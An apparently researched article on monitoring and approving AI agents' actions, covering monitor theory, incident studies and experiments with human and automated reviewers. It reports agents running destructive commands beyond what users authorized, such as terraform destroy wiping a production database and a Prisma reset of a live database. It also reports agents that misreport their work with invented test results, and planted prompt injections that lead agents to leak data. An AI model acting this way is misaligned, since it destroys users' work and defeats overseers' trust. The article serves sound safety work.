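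Ray proves more generally that, for any information a reviewer has and any miss rate the operator will tolerate, there is a minimum false-block rate that no model or combination of models using the same information can beat. More detailed information never raises that minimum, but it doesn't always lower it. The result applies to a single decision and assumes that blocking does not change what the reviewer sees.

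### When a full log of actions is enough

One way to enlarge the view is to give the reviewer the log of everything the agent has done. If the session started in state s₀ and the agent ran a₁ to aₙ, the current state is

sₙ = T(… T(T(s₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₙ).

A reviewer who can calculate sₙ can also calculate h(sₙ, a) for the next action *a*. This is possible only if the starting state is known, the state fully determines each action's effects, no other person or program changes the state, and the reviewer is able to work out the result.

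An agent seldom starts from a known state, because it usually joins a project that already has files, startup scripts and a history. In the web shop, the colleague wrote the deployment scripts before the session began, so the log shows them only if the agent listed the folder and the harness kept the output.

The same command can also have different effects from one run to the next. A command that installs the newest version of a package depends on what the package's maintainers have published by then, and a command with a time limit may finish on one run but stop halfway on a slower one. Messages between computers can also get lost. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes two cases in which an operator withdraws an agent's access to its tools. In the first, every gateway that controls the tools receives the change, but in the second, one gateway misses it and lets another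 call through. The records up to the handover are identical in both cases, so a reviewer who has only those records cannot confirm that the access is gone.

Other people and programs can also change the state that the agent acts on. The agent's log is the same whether or not a colleague has removed the practice copy of `orders`. The harness can change the state too. If it restarts the shell without recording the restart, the log still contains the line that set `OUT`, so a reader would conclude that the variable has a value, even though the restart cleared it.

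Lastly, the reviewer must be able to work out the outcome, which people find hard even with a complete record. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who had a full chronological log still approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests.

For programs in general, no method can always calculate the outcome. Suppose the agent submits this from `packages/deploy`:

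`python3 job.py; rm -rf build`

The shell deletes the scripts only after `job.py` finishes. A reviewer who could always predict whether such a line does harm could therefore predict, for any program put in place of `job.py`, whether it ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no method solves it for every program.

The proof does not prevent a reviewer from understanding the many scripts that are short and easy to follow. If the harness stops every command after ten minutes, anyone can also settle the question by running the command for ten minutes in a faithful copy of the environment, though the verdict then no longer comes from reading the command alone.

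The same limit can apply to a reviewer's own rules. Ray shows that if a rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can decide for every set of rules whether those rules would ever block anything. A program can decide this if the counters only go up and the language meets a few other restrictions. Such rules can still express a daily spending cap or a ban on sending messages after the user withdraws permission.

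### How a monitor's memory limits its rules

Computer scientists studied reviewers of this kind long before language models. Schneider analyzed execution monitors in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). These programs watch another program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating system access controls are examples.

Schneider's best-known example is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two internal states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and then rejects any attempt to send.

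A reviewer who judges each action separately has only one internal state, so the reviewer can allow every message or block every message, but cannot enforce a rule that depends on what happened earlier. Two states are enough to enforce the rule here, and Schneider expected most practical rules to need only modest memory.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it records which events have happened but not their order. This is enough for some well-known rules, such as one that prevents a consultant who has seen one company's files from opening a competitor's. Fong proves that it isn't enough for every rule, using a policy that permits the sequences *abcd* and *badc* but not *abdc*. After *a* and *b*, the monitor's record is the same whichever came first, so it cannot determine whether *c* or *d* should come next.

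The restarted shell is a practical case, because `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` is safe if the agent sets `OUT` after the restart but not if it sets `OUT` before. A monitor that remembers the assignment and the restart, but not their order, must treat the two sessions alike. Fong's extended version, which can forget events, could handle this by dropping the assignment from memory at each restart.

Fong arranges monitors by the information they keep, with full history at the top and no memory at the bottom. A monitor that can distinguish more histories can enforce more rules. Per-action review is at the bottom if each review request contains only the command.

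The ranking holds only for a fixed description of events. Fong notes that if each event carries its position in the sequence, a monitor that ignores order can enforce everything that a full-history monitor can. Similarly, a harness can make up for a reviewer's lack of memory by adding the relevant state to each request. For example, if it adds the current directory, the reviewer can apply rules about directories.

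Memory does not help a monitor that misses the relevant events. Schneider's rule works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending a message, and he warns that some of these may lie deep inside the program. An agent's Python script can read a file and contact a server without either step appearing in the command. *Tether* (2026) addresses both problems by running each proposed action in a temporary sandbox, observing its requests to the operating system, and tracking where data goes over many steps.

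A monitor cannot enforce some rules even with a perfect record of one session. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that schedules meetings and may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user's free hours are the same in two runs, but the assistant offers Tuesday when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday when it is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable by itself, and the leak shows only when someone compares the two. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no leaks of this kind. Harm under such rules depends on how runs compare, so h(s, a), which takes one state and one action, cannot describe it.

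### Blocking whatever is unclear

The reviewer can avoid misses by blocking every action whose effect is unclear. This is consistent with the proof, since it sets b to 1, and it is the right choice in the 2% example if the only options are to allow or to block. Schneider similarly notes that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but it may forbid harmless runs too, and the strictest rule permits nothing.

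When an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the expected loss from blocking it is about five times that from allowing it. Even at 2%, blocking 100 such actions has an expected loss of 490, compared with 50 for checking the state before each one, if the check is reliable and each check counts as a loss of 0.5. For an action like `rm -rf build`, running `pwd -P` and listing the folder may be enough.

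A strict limit on misses can lead a reviewer to block nearly everything. Ray gave 23 models 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful, and set each model's threshold to keep the share of harmful instructions it missed within a chosen limit. At a 5% limit, every threshold blocked everything. That result is weak evidence about the models, because the method needs at least 19 harmful examples to support a 5% limit, and splitting the 35 in half left at most 18 for setting the threshold. At a 10% limit, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed only about 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

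Missing information has a similar effect. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and they tested it with a gate that blocks both violations and unknowns. One agent completed 86.7% of its harmless tasks without the gate and 83.3% with it. When the monitor received only part of the record, completion fell to 76.7%.

In practice, a blocked agent tries something else, but the penalty of 5 for a needless block assumes it only loses a little time. An agent that cannot run `rm -rf build` may submit `find build -delete`, and the reviewer then faces the same question about the same folder. Ray ran a small agent through 949 tasks that included attempts to hijack it. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls and lowered task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the gate stopped 34 attacks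 that had succeeded without it, while 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that a gate that refuses an action and lets the agent continue can prevent a wrong action but cannot make the agent take the right one. If an agent corrects 1,200 orders in an open transaction and the reviewer blocks `COMMIT` because its text doesn't list the changes, the corrections disappear when the connection closes.

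## Incidents in which the effect depended on unseen state

Hidden state can defeat any reviewer in principle, but the proof does not show how often this happens in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of real cases, analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The same team was also building YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

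### What 290 public reports show

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Most (205) are GitHub issues, which are public bug reports on software projects. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The team left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

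The researchers first labeled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers refined the definitions as they reviewed its labels. They classed 158 reports as incidents (confirmed harm), 49 as exploits (a demonstrated attack), and 83 as weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated harm). The damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, while the cause figures cover all 290 reports, each of which can have more than one cause.

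In 52 reports, a filter on shell commands failed because it checked the text of the command and not its effect. Some of these filters blocked `rm` but not the many other ways to delete a file, such as Python's `os.remove`. Others treated a program as safe and allowed it, but an attacker then added arguments that made it run arbitrary code.

Another 31 reports involved what the researchers call an uninformative approval, in which the approval prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. Their example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`.

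The study has no category for hidden-state cases, so neither number is a count of them. A dangerous argument is visible in the command, and one of the 31 uninformative approvals happened because a fault in Codex displayed only the part of a command before `&&`. Some accidents that did depend on hidden state may be counted in other categories, such as the 130 reports in which the model chose a wrong action. In 80 reports the harness approved actions automatically, so no one would have read a more informative prompt.

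Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. This may be partly because commands like `rm` produce no output. In another 11%, the agent gave a false account of events, such as invented test results.

Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether users recovered, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial), often of work not yet committed to version control. Users could easily undo the damage in 31% of cases, and recovery took substantial effort in the remaining 29%.

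Public reports can't show how often these incidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a report. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and Gemini for 32, but that may only reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. The 40% is probably too high for accidents in general, since people have less reason to write about a file they restored in a minute. The reports also omit damage that nobody noticed and harmless commands that reviewers blocked, so they can't be used to calculate a false-block rate.

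### Wrong folders, placeholders and uncommitted work

Zhong and colleagues list every report with a one-line summary. In the five reports below, the outcome depended on something that may not be visible in the command.

| Action | State that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code runs `rm -rf *` | The shell had lost its current directory after the user interrupted it | The command ran in the project's main folder instead of `Builds/Xcode` |
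| Claude Code runs `rm -rf` to clear a build folder | The shell was in the repository's main folder | Loss of the version history, including at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else |
| Anthropic's Cowork agent copies files, then deletes the originals | The files on disk were empty placeholders for documents in iCloud | Loss of 110 legal documents |
| Claude Code removes old working copies of a project | They contained junctions, which are Windows links to other folders | Loss of the user's Windows profile folders |
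| Copilot runs a set-up command for a new web project | The shell was in the wrong folder | Loss of everything in the user's development folder |

The iCloud case would have been hard to catch even with the full log. A reviewer would have seen the agent make a copy before deleting anything, which is normally the careful way to do it.

A larger group of summaries, at least eleven, describes an agent discarding uncommitted work with commands such as `git reset --hard` or `git restore .`. In one case, the agent destroyed two days of changes. A plain `git reset --hard` leaves the files as they are when there are no uncommitted changes, so the damage depends on state. But a reviewer had grounds to refuse without checking that state, because these commands are well known to be risky and one of the users had already prohibited `git` commands.

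Few of the summaries mention who approved the command. In one that does, a user approved `rm -rf` on configuration files several times without reading the prompts, so adding the current directory to the prompt would not have helped.

A reviewer who reads the prompt can rely on the directory it shows only if the harness reports it correctly. In *Shell working_directory ignored in multi-repo workspaces*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes an agent that asked to run `git` in one repository and got results from another. The line under the output still listed the requested repository as the current directory.

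In other accidents the mistake was in the command itself. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` but did not quote the name, so the shell expanded `~` to the path of the user's home directory. A reviewer who knows the shell could have caught the mistake by reading the command.

It is unclear whether a Cursor accident on July 28, 2026 depended on unseen state. An agent tried to delete a temporary folder while its shell was inside that folder, and Windows began deleting the whole drive, removing about 210,000 files in 40 seconds. The user, Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, blames the combination of the current directory and the command's quotation marks. Cursor's staff blame only the quotation marks, which were visible in the command. If they are right, the current directory made no difference. The agent treated the result as a failed cleanup, even though the error messages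 listed folders far outside the one it meant to delete.

### `terraform destroy` with the old state file

Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud resources, such as servers and databases, to match a configuration. It records the resources it manages in a state file. The command `terraform destroy` deletes all the resources recorded there, though it contains none of their names.

On the evening of February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online school DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the school's course platform, although Claude advised him to keep them separate. He had also changed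 computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the platform and began building everything again. Grigorev stopped the process when he saw a long list of new resources, but it had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev asked Claude to find the duplicates and delete them with the AWS command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer and pointed Claude to the folder for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice. Claude then said it would run `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created the resources and deleting them that way would be "cleaner and simpler".

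Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue. He assumed that the state file covered only the duplicates, but it now covered the course platform. The command deleted the platform's network, servers, automatic backups and database, which held two and a half years of homework and projects. AWS later found a backup that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

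Before Claude swapped the files, the same command would have deleted only duplicates, so the two moments are nearly a matched pair, one safe and one dangerous. Claude's explanation applied equally to both, since Terraform had created both the duplicates and the platform. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` could not have reached the platform until Claude swapped in the old state file, which correctly recorded it.

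A person expected this step but never formally approved it. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete, which would have included the database, and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation.

The loss therefore involved both missing information and misjudgment. Grigorev did not know about the swap, but he had learned earlier that evening how much depended on the state file, and he had just given the agent a second one. He blames himself for delegating Terraform commands to the agent. He didn't lack expertise, as *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him, mentions that he covers Terraform in his courses. He now keeps the state file in shared online storage, reviews every plan by hand and runs destructive commands himself.

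### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

In July 2025 the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The agent could not rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new folder with `mkdir` and moving the files there.

On Windows, the effect of a command such as `move notes.txt ..\archive` depends on whether a folder called `archive` already exists. If it does, the file goes into it. If nothing called `archive` exists, the file moves to the parent folder and is renamed `archive`. A second file moved the same way can then replace the first.

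According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, Gupta's analysis is that `mkdir` failed and the agent continued as if the folder existed. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to reverse them failed, according to the database's *Incident 1178*.

It is less clear whether the agent lacked the information or overlooked it. A comment on *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which Gupta posted as anuraag2601, quotes the agent's explanation that `mkdir` "likely failed silently". The word "likely" suggests that the agent was guessing afterwards. If `mkdir` returned an error, the agent misread it. If it returned nothing, the agent had no warning, but it could have listed the folder before moving anything.

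The database's description does not mention whether Gupta approved the moves one by one. A reviewer doing so would have read a sensible plan followed by commands that matched it. The reviewer could have learned that the first `move` would rename a file only by checking the result of `mkdir` or looking at the disk.

### A live database in place of a disposable one

Prisma is a tool for managing the structure of a database. It stores each change to the structure as a script called a migration. To plan a new migration, older versions replayed all the earlier ones in a second database, the "shadow database". They emptied this database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, an article for Prisma. Some hosting companies do not let Prisma create the shadow database, so the developer has to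 supply the address of one.

The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page dates one such loss to July 28, 2026. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands without confirmation. Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, gives the fullest account of the developer's Reddit post. Its title quotes the agent's admission that the database was destroyed and that the agent was to blame.

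The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site.

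Nobody approved this command, but an approval prompt could easily have misled a reviewer. `migrate diff` sounds like a comparison, and the command would have been harmless with the address of an empty scratch database. An address doesn't show whether its database holds real users' data. Even so, this case depends less on hidden state than the Terraform one. The command included the live database's address, and Prisma's documentation warns developers not to use their main database as the shadow database. A reviewer who recognized the address and knew what the option does could have refused without looking anything up.

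Madden describes another loss in which the database address was harder to see. A user asked an agent to change one field, and the agent ended up deleting 87 tables. The project's `.env` file, which stores settings such as the database address, pointed to the live database. Madden attributes the loss partly to error messages that include the option for overriding a warning. If the agent used such an option, a reviewer could have seen a sign of danger in the command, but not which database was at risk.

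Prisma 8, the version that Madden's article promotes, does not use a shadow database. It also runs a migration only if the database is at the version the migration starts from. Madden expects this check to stop a migration when the `.env` file points to the wrong database. But if the test and live databases are at the same version, either one will pass the check.

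## What human reviewers catch and miss

Few accounts of these incidents mention anyone reading the command before it ran, so they don't show how well people review commands. A reviewer can approve a dangerous action because they overlook something in the prompt, or because the prompt omits the fact that makes the action dangerous. Adding the current directory to the prompt supplies a missing fact, but it only helps reviewers who read the prompt.

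### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show how many harmful commands a reviewer catches. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 commands are harmful. A reviewer who blocks all 5, plus 25 harmless ones, approves 97% of the commands. Blocking 30 commands at random gives the same approval rate but catches only 3% of the harmful ones on average.

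Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. They probably read plans more closely than individual commands, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, but they are unlikely to have a similar preference about a command like `npm test`.

### Dangerous commands in plain sight

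A better test of reviewers is to plant a dangerous command and see who stops it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

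The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more of the total than the automated reviewer blocked alone.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, so it is unclear whether they became worse at spotting danger or just more willing to approve everything.

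The testers may have been less careful than usual because the code wasn't theirs, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made automated review the default.

Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

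None of this shows how well a careful person can review actions. In March, Anthropic wrote that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The experiment doesn't test hidden state either, because the danger was visible in the prompt. The 89% is also a score for danger visible in the text. But the result suggests a limit on what a more informative prompt can achieve. If a harness displayed the current directory, and reviewers noticed a wrong directory as often as these testers noticed a dangerous command, they would stop about 17% of deletions in the wrong folder early in a session and about 5% later on. The real numbers could well be lower, since a reviewer also has to know what the folder contains.

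### Four versions of an approval prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing facts matter. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note, fills a file called `report.csv` with the individual invoices, and requests approval to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's rule only because the agent put the individual invoices in the file several steps earlier.

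The team designed an approval prompt for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and compared it with three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
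|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The reviewers with more information also blocked more safe requests, but this explains only a small part of the improvement. The miss rate and the false-block rate added up to 63.3% with the short description and 38.3% with the ledger. The sum would have been 100% if each dangerous case had looked identical to its safe twin. It was lower even with the short description, perhaps partly because a third of the unsafe requests involved a violation that the request itself could reveal, such as sending something to a prohibited recipient.

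Reviewers missed some violations even when the request made them evident. Those with the log approved 10 of 40 such unsafe requests, and those with the ledger approved 7 of 40.

Reading the extra information also takes time. At 33 seconds each, 100 decisions take 55 minutes, and Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day in response to permission prompts. Prompts this detailed are practical only if the harness shows far fewer of them.

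### What the ledger adds to a log

The ledger depends on lineage tracking, which means recording what each file came from. A recorder that the agent cannot alter logs every tool call, with its actual arguments and effects. If the agent writes a file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the tracker gives z′ the ancestry of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

`report.csv` therefore has the raw invoice rows as an ancestor, and so would any copy of it. The tracker keeps this ancestry even if the agent used nothing from an input, because dropping it could hide a sensitive source. But a file of genuine totals also descends from the raw rows, so ancestry alone cannot distinguish it from `report.csv`. The recorder also has to capture what the agent did with the rows, and in the example one event shows that the agent selected the raw rows.

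Hossain and colleagues arrange this evidence according to four principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The prompt quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't rely on memory.
- Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from the recorder, and the system checks again if they change after the review.
- Combine the consequence. One statement explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It leaves the reviewer to decide whether that breaks the rule.
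- Keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the events behind the statement, and the prompt marks missing evidence as missing.

In the web shop, a prompt like this could show the request for a clean compile next to a statement that `rm -rf build` deletes deployment scripts. It could not show who wrote the scripts, because the colleague wrote them before the recorder started, so under the fourth principle it should mark their origin as unknown.

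How much the arrangement helps beyond the facts themselves is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, participants and scenarios, the team estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the true effect could be a large improvement, nothing or a slight worsening. The evidence that showing more facts helps is stronger, since unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the short description.

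The ledger showed no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. The researchers suspect that one statement is too compressed for a long chain, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. Either would also suit many hidden-state accidents, such as the Terraform one, where the reviewer had to connect an unpacked folder, a replaced state file and a command to delete everything the file listed.

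The volunteers also had an easier job than most reviewers because they made only 12 decisions and, on average, half the requests contained a violation. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. Anthropic's testers are closer to that situation, since each saw one planted command among many ordinary prompts.

### When the monitor has to find the violation

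The study of volunteers assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In real use, a monitor has to work out the consequence, so the team tested the monitor separately, without human reviewers. They used 120 unsafe and 120 matching safe requests, made from 24 pairs of scenarios. The monitor flagged 107 of the unsafe requests (89.2%), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It wrongly flagged 5 of the safe requests and returned "unknown" for 2.

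The team then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier events, the full monitor caught 69. Without lineage links it caught 48, and without any accumulated state it caught 16. It caught 51 when it received only part of the record, which is likely to happen wherever some tools don't report what they do.

The monitor reduced harmful effects without human help when it was used as a gate. Two small agents caused unauthorized effects in 110 of 240 attack runs without the gate and in 13 with it. The runs repeat the same 24 attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 240 different attacks would be.

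A summary can also make a reviewer too trusting. If the monitor misses the link between the invoice rows and `report.csv`, the reviewer may believe its reassuring summary and not open the log. Hossain and colleagues propose testing this with deliberately wrong summaries.

### The right action in the wrong mode

Psychologists studied a similar problem long before AI agents existed. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 reports of people doing something they had not intended. One category was the mode error, in which a person's action is right for the situation they think they are in but not for the actual one. The name comes from text editors with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then lost the ability to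 undo the damage.

Norman points out that in such cases the person's intention and execution are both correct, and only their reading of the situation is wrong. The same is true of `rm -rf build` in `packages/deploy`. The agent misreads the situation, and the description "Clean build output" leads the reviewer to make the same mistake. Norman adds that people can catch a slip only if something alerts them to the mismatch between what they intended and what they did. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so its output doesn't reveal the mismatch.

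Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, found that automation makes modes harder to track. An early text editor changed mode only when its user told it to, but an aircraft's flight management system can also change mode by itself, for example when the plane reaches a set altitude. Two pilots also give the system instructions, so each may lose track of earlier inputs that determine what the next input will do. The same difficulty arises in an agent's session when a colleague changes a database or the harness restarts a shell.

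Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted takeoff, 65% did not realize that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, and only four handled the automation entirely correctly. Some could describe the settings afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Similarly, Alexey Grigorev taught Terraform but still let `terraform destroy` run with the wrong state file.

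### Air Inter Flight 148

On January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud. Its pilots could set the autopilot's descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. Both settings used the same knob and display window, and a button switched between them. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*.

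The captain had planned a 3.3-degree descent, or about 800 feet per minute. The plane instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

The French investigators could not establish the cause with certainty. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) rates two explanations as "quite probable". The pilots may have thought the autopilot was in angle mode after forgetting to switch it or pressing the wrong button. Alternatively, the captain may have known it was in vertical-speed mode but entered "33" automatically because it was the number from the briefing. The investigators considered a fault in the controls unlikely but could not rule it out.

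Under both explanations, the meaning of "33" depended on the mode, but only the first explanation is a mode error in Norman's sense. The Commission of Investigation estimated from reported incidents that crews made mode errors of this kind, and failed to notice them for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. At that rate, the 1.4 million hours that A320s had flown by the end of 1992 would have produced about 14 such errors. The investigators warned that incident reports tend to undercount errors.

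The crew could see the mode on the panel, near the number, and other instruments showed the plane descending about four times as fast as planned. In the report's chapter on *Direct Causes of the Accident*, the investigators say the pilots failed to notice because they were concentrating on lining the plane up with the runway, communicated little, and skipped many of the required checks. The investigators also blame the display, which suited normal flying but did too little to alert a crew that had made an error. The co-pilot was in effect a second reviewer who could see the relevant state, but the plane still crashed.

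After the accident, a new version of the display showed the vertical speed as "-3300". A pilot who expects "-3.3" is much more likely to notice four digits than a missing decimal point. Writing `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/packages/deploy/build` instead of `rm -rf build` helps in a similar way, because the reviewer no longer has to combine the command with a directory shown elsewhere.

An experiment on text editing suggests that displaying the current mode helps prevent mode errors, but making people maintain it helps more. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, asked 24 people to insert words into a document while a second computer kept interrupting them. In some trials the screen turned dark pink whenever the editor was in insert mode. In others, people had to hold down a foot pedal to stay in insert mode. Both methods reduced mode errors,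 but the pedal reduced them more. The researchers argue that people can ignore a color on the screen but not the pressure of their own foot on a pedal.

A line in the prompt showing the current directory resembles the pink screen. OpenAI requires Codex to specify a working directory with every command, which is closer to the pedal because the agent has to supply the state each time it acts. The comparison works less well for the reviewer, because both methods only add a line of text that is easy to skip.

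## Automated reviewers that read the history or query the state

Fatigue doesn't affect an automated reviewer. When Anthropic compared one with 1,053 testers, its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Its ability to catch problems depends more on which parts of the session the harness gives it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer reads the agent's earlier actions but not their results. In Codex's Auto-review, the reviewer reads both, but it runs only when an action would leave the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works.

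### Auto mode reads actions without their results

Claude Code allows file reads, which change nothing, and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can check later in version control, without sending them to a reviewer. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them.

The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. An action that passes runs at once. If an action is flagged, the classifier reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions never need this second stage, which keeps costs down. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another way, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

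According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from read-only lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool output, where an attacker may have planted instructions. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to send the project's passwords somewhere, the classifier can reject that action without reading the page. This filtering applies to the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In newer versions, Anthropic's server can review the actions instead.

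Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Showing it only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Withholding outputs prevents the classifier from determining where the agent got its information. In Anthropic's example, an agent tries to act on a job called `abc123`, which the user never mentioned. The classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name by querying the system or made it up. In the Gemini CLI accident, such a classifier would have received `mkdir` followed by a series of `move` commands, but nothing showing whether `mkdir` had worked. In the web shop, it could infer where the shell is from `cd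 packages/deploy`, provided that Claude Code doesn't drop the `cd` as a read-only lookup. But if the agent had listed the folder, the names of the deployment scripts would be in the output, which the classifier never receives.

The history does show state that the agent's own actions created. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has instructions to judge what the script does, so it can connect `npm test` with an earlier edit to `package.json`. But if the user has given standing approval for `npm test`, Claude Code normally runs the command without consulting the classifier.

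### What auto mode misses

Anthropic tested auto mode in March 2026 on its employees' actual tool calls, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick stage had stopped. The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

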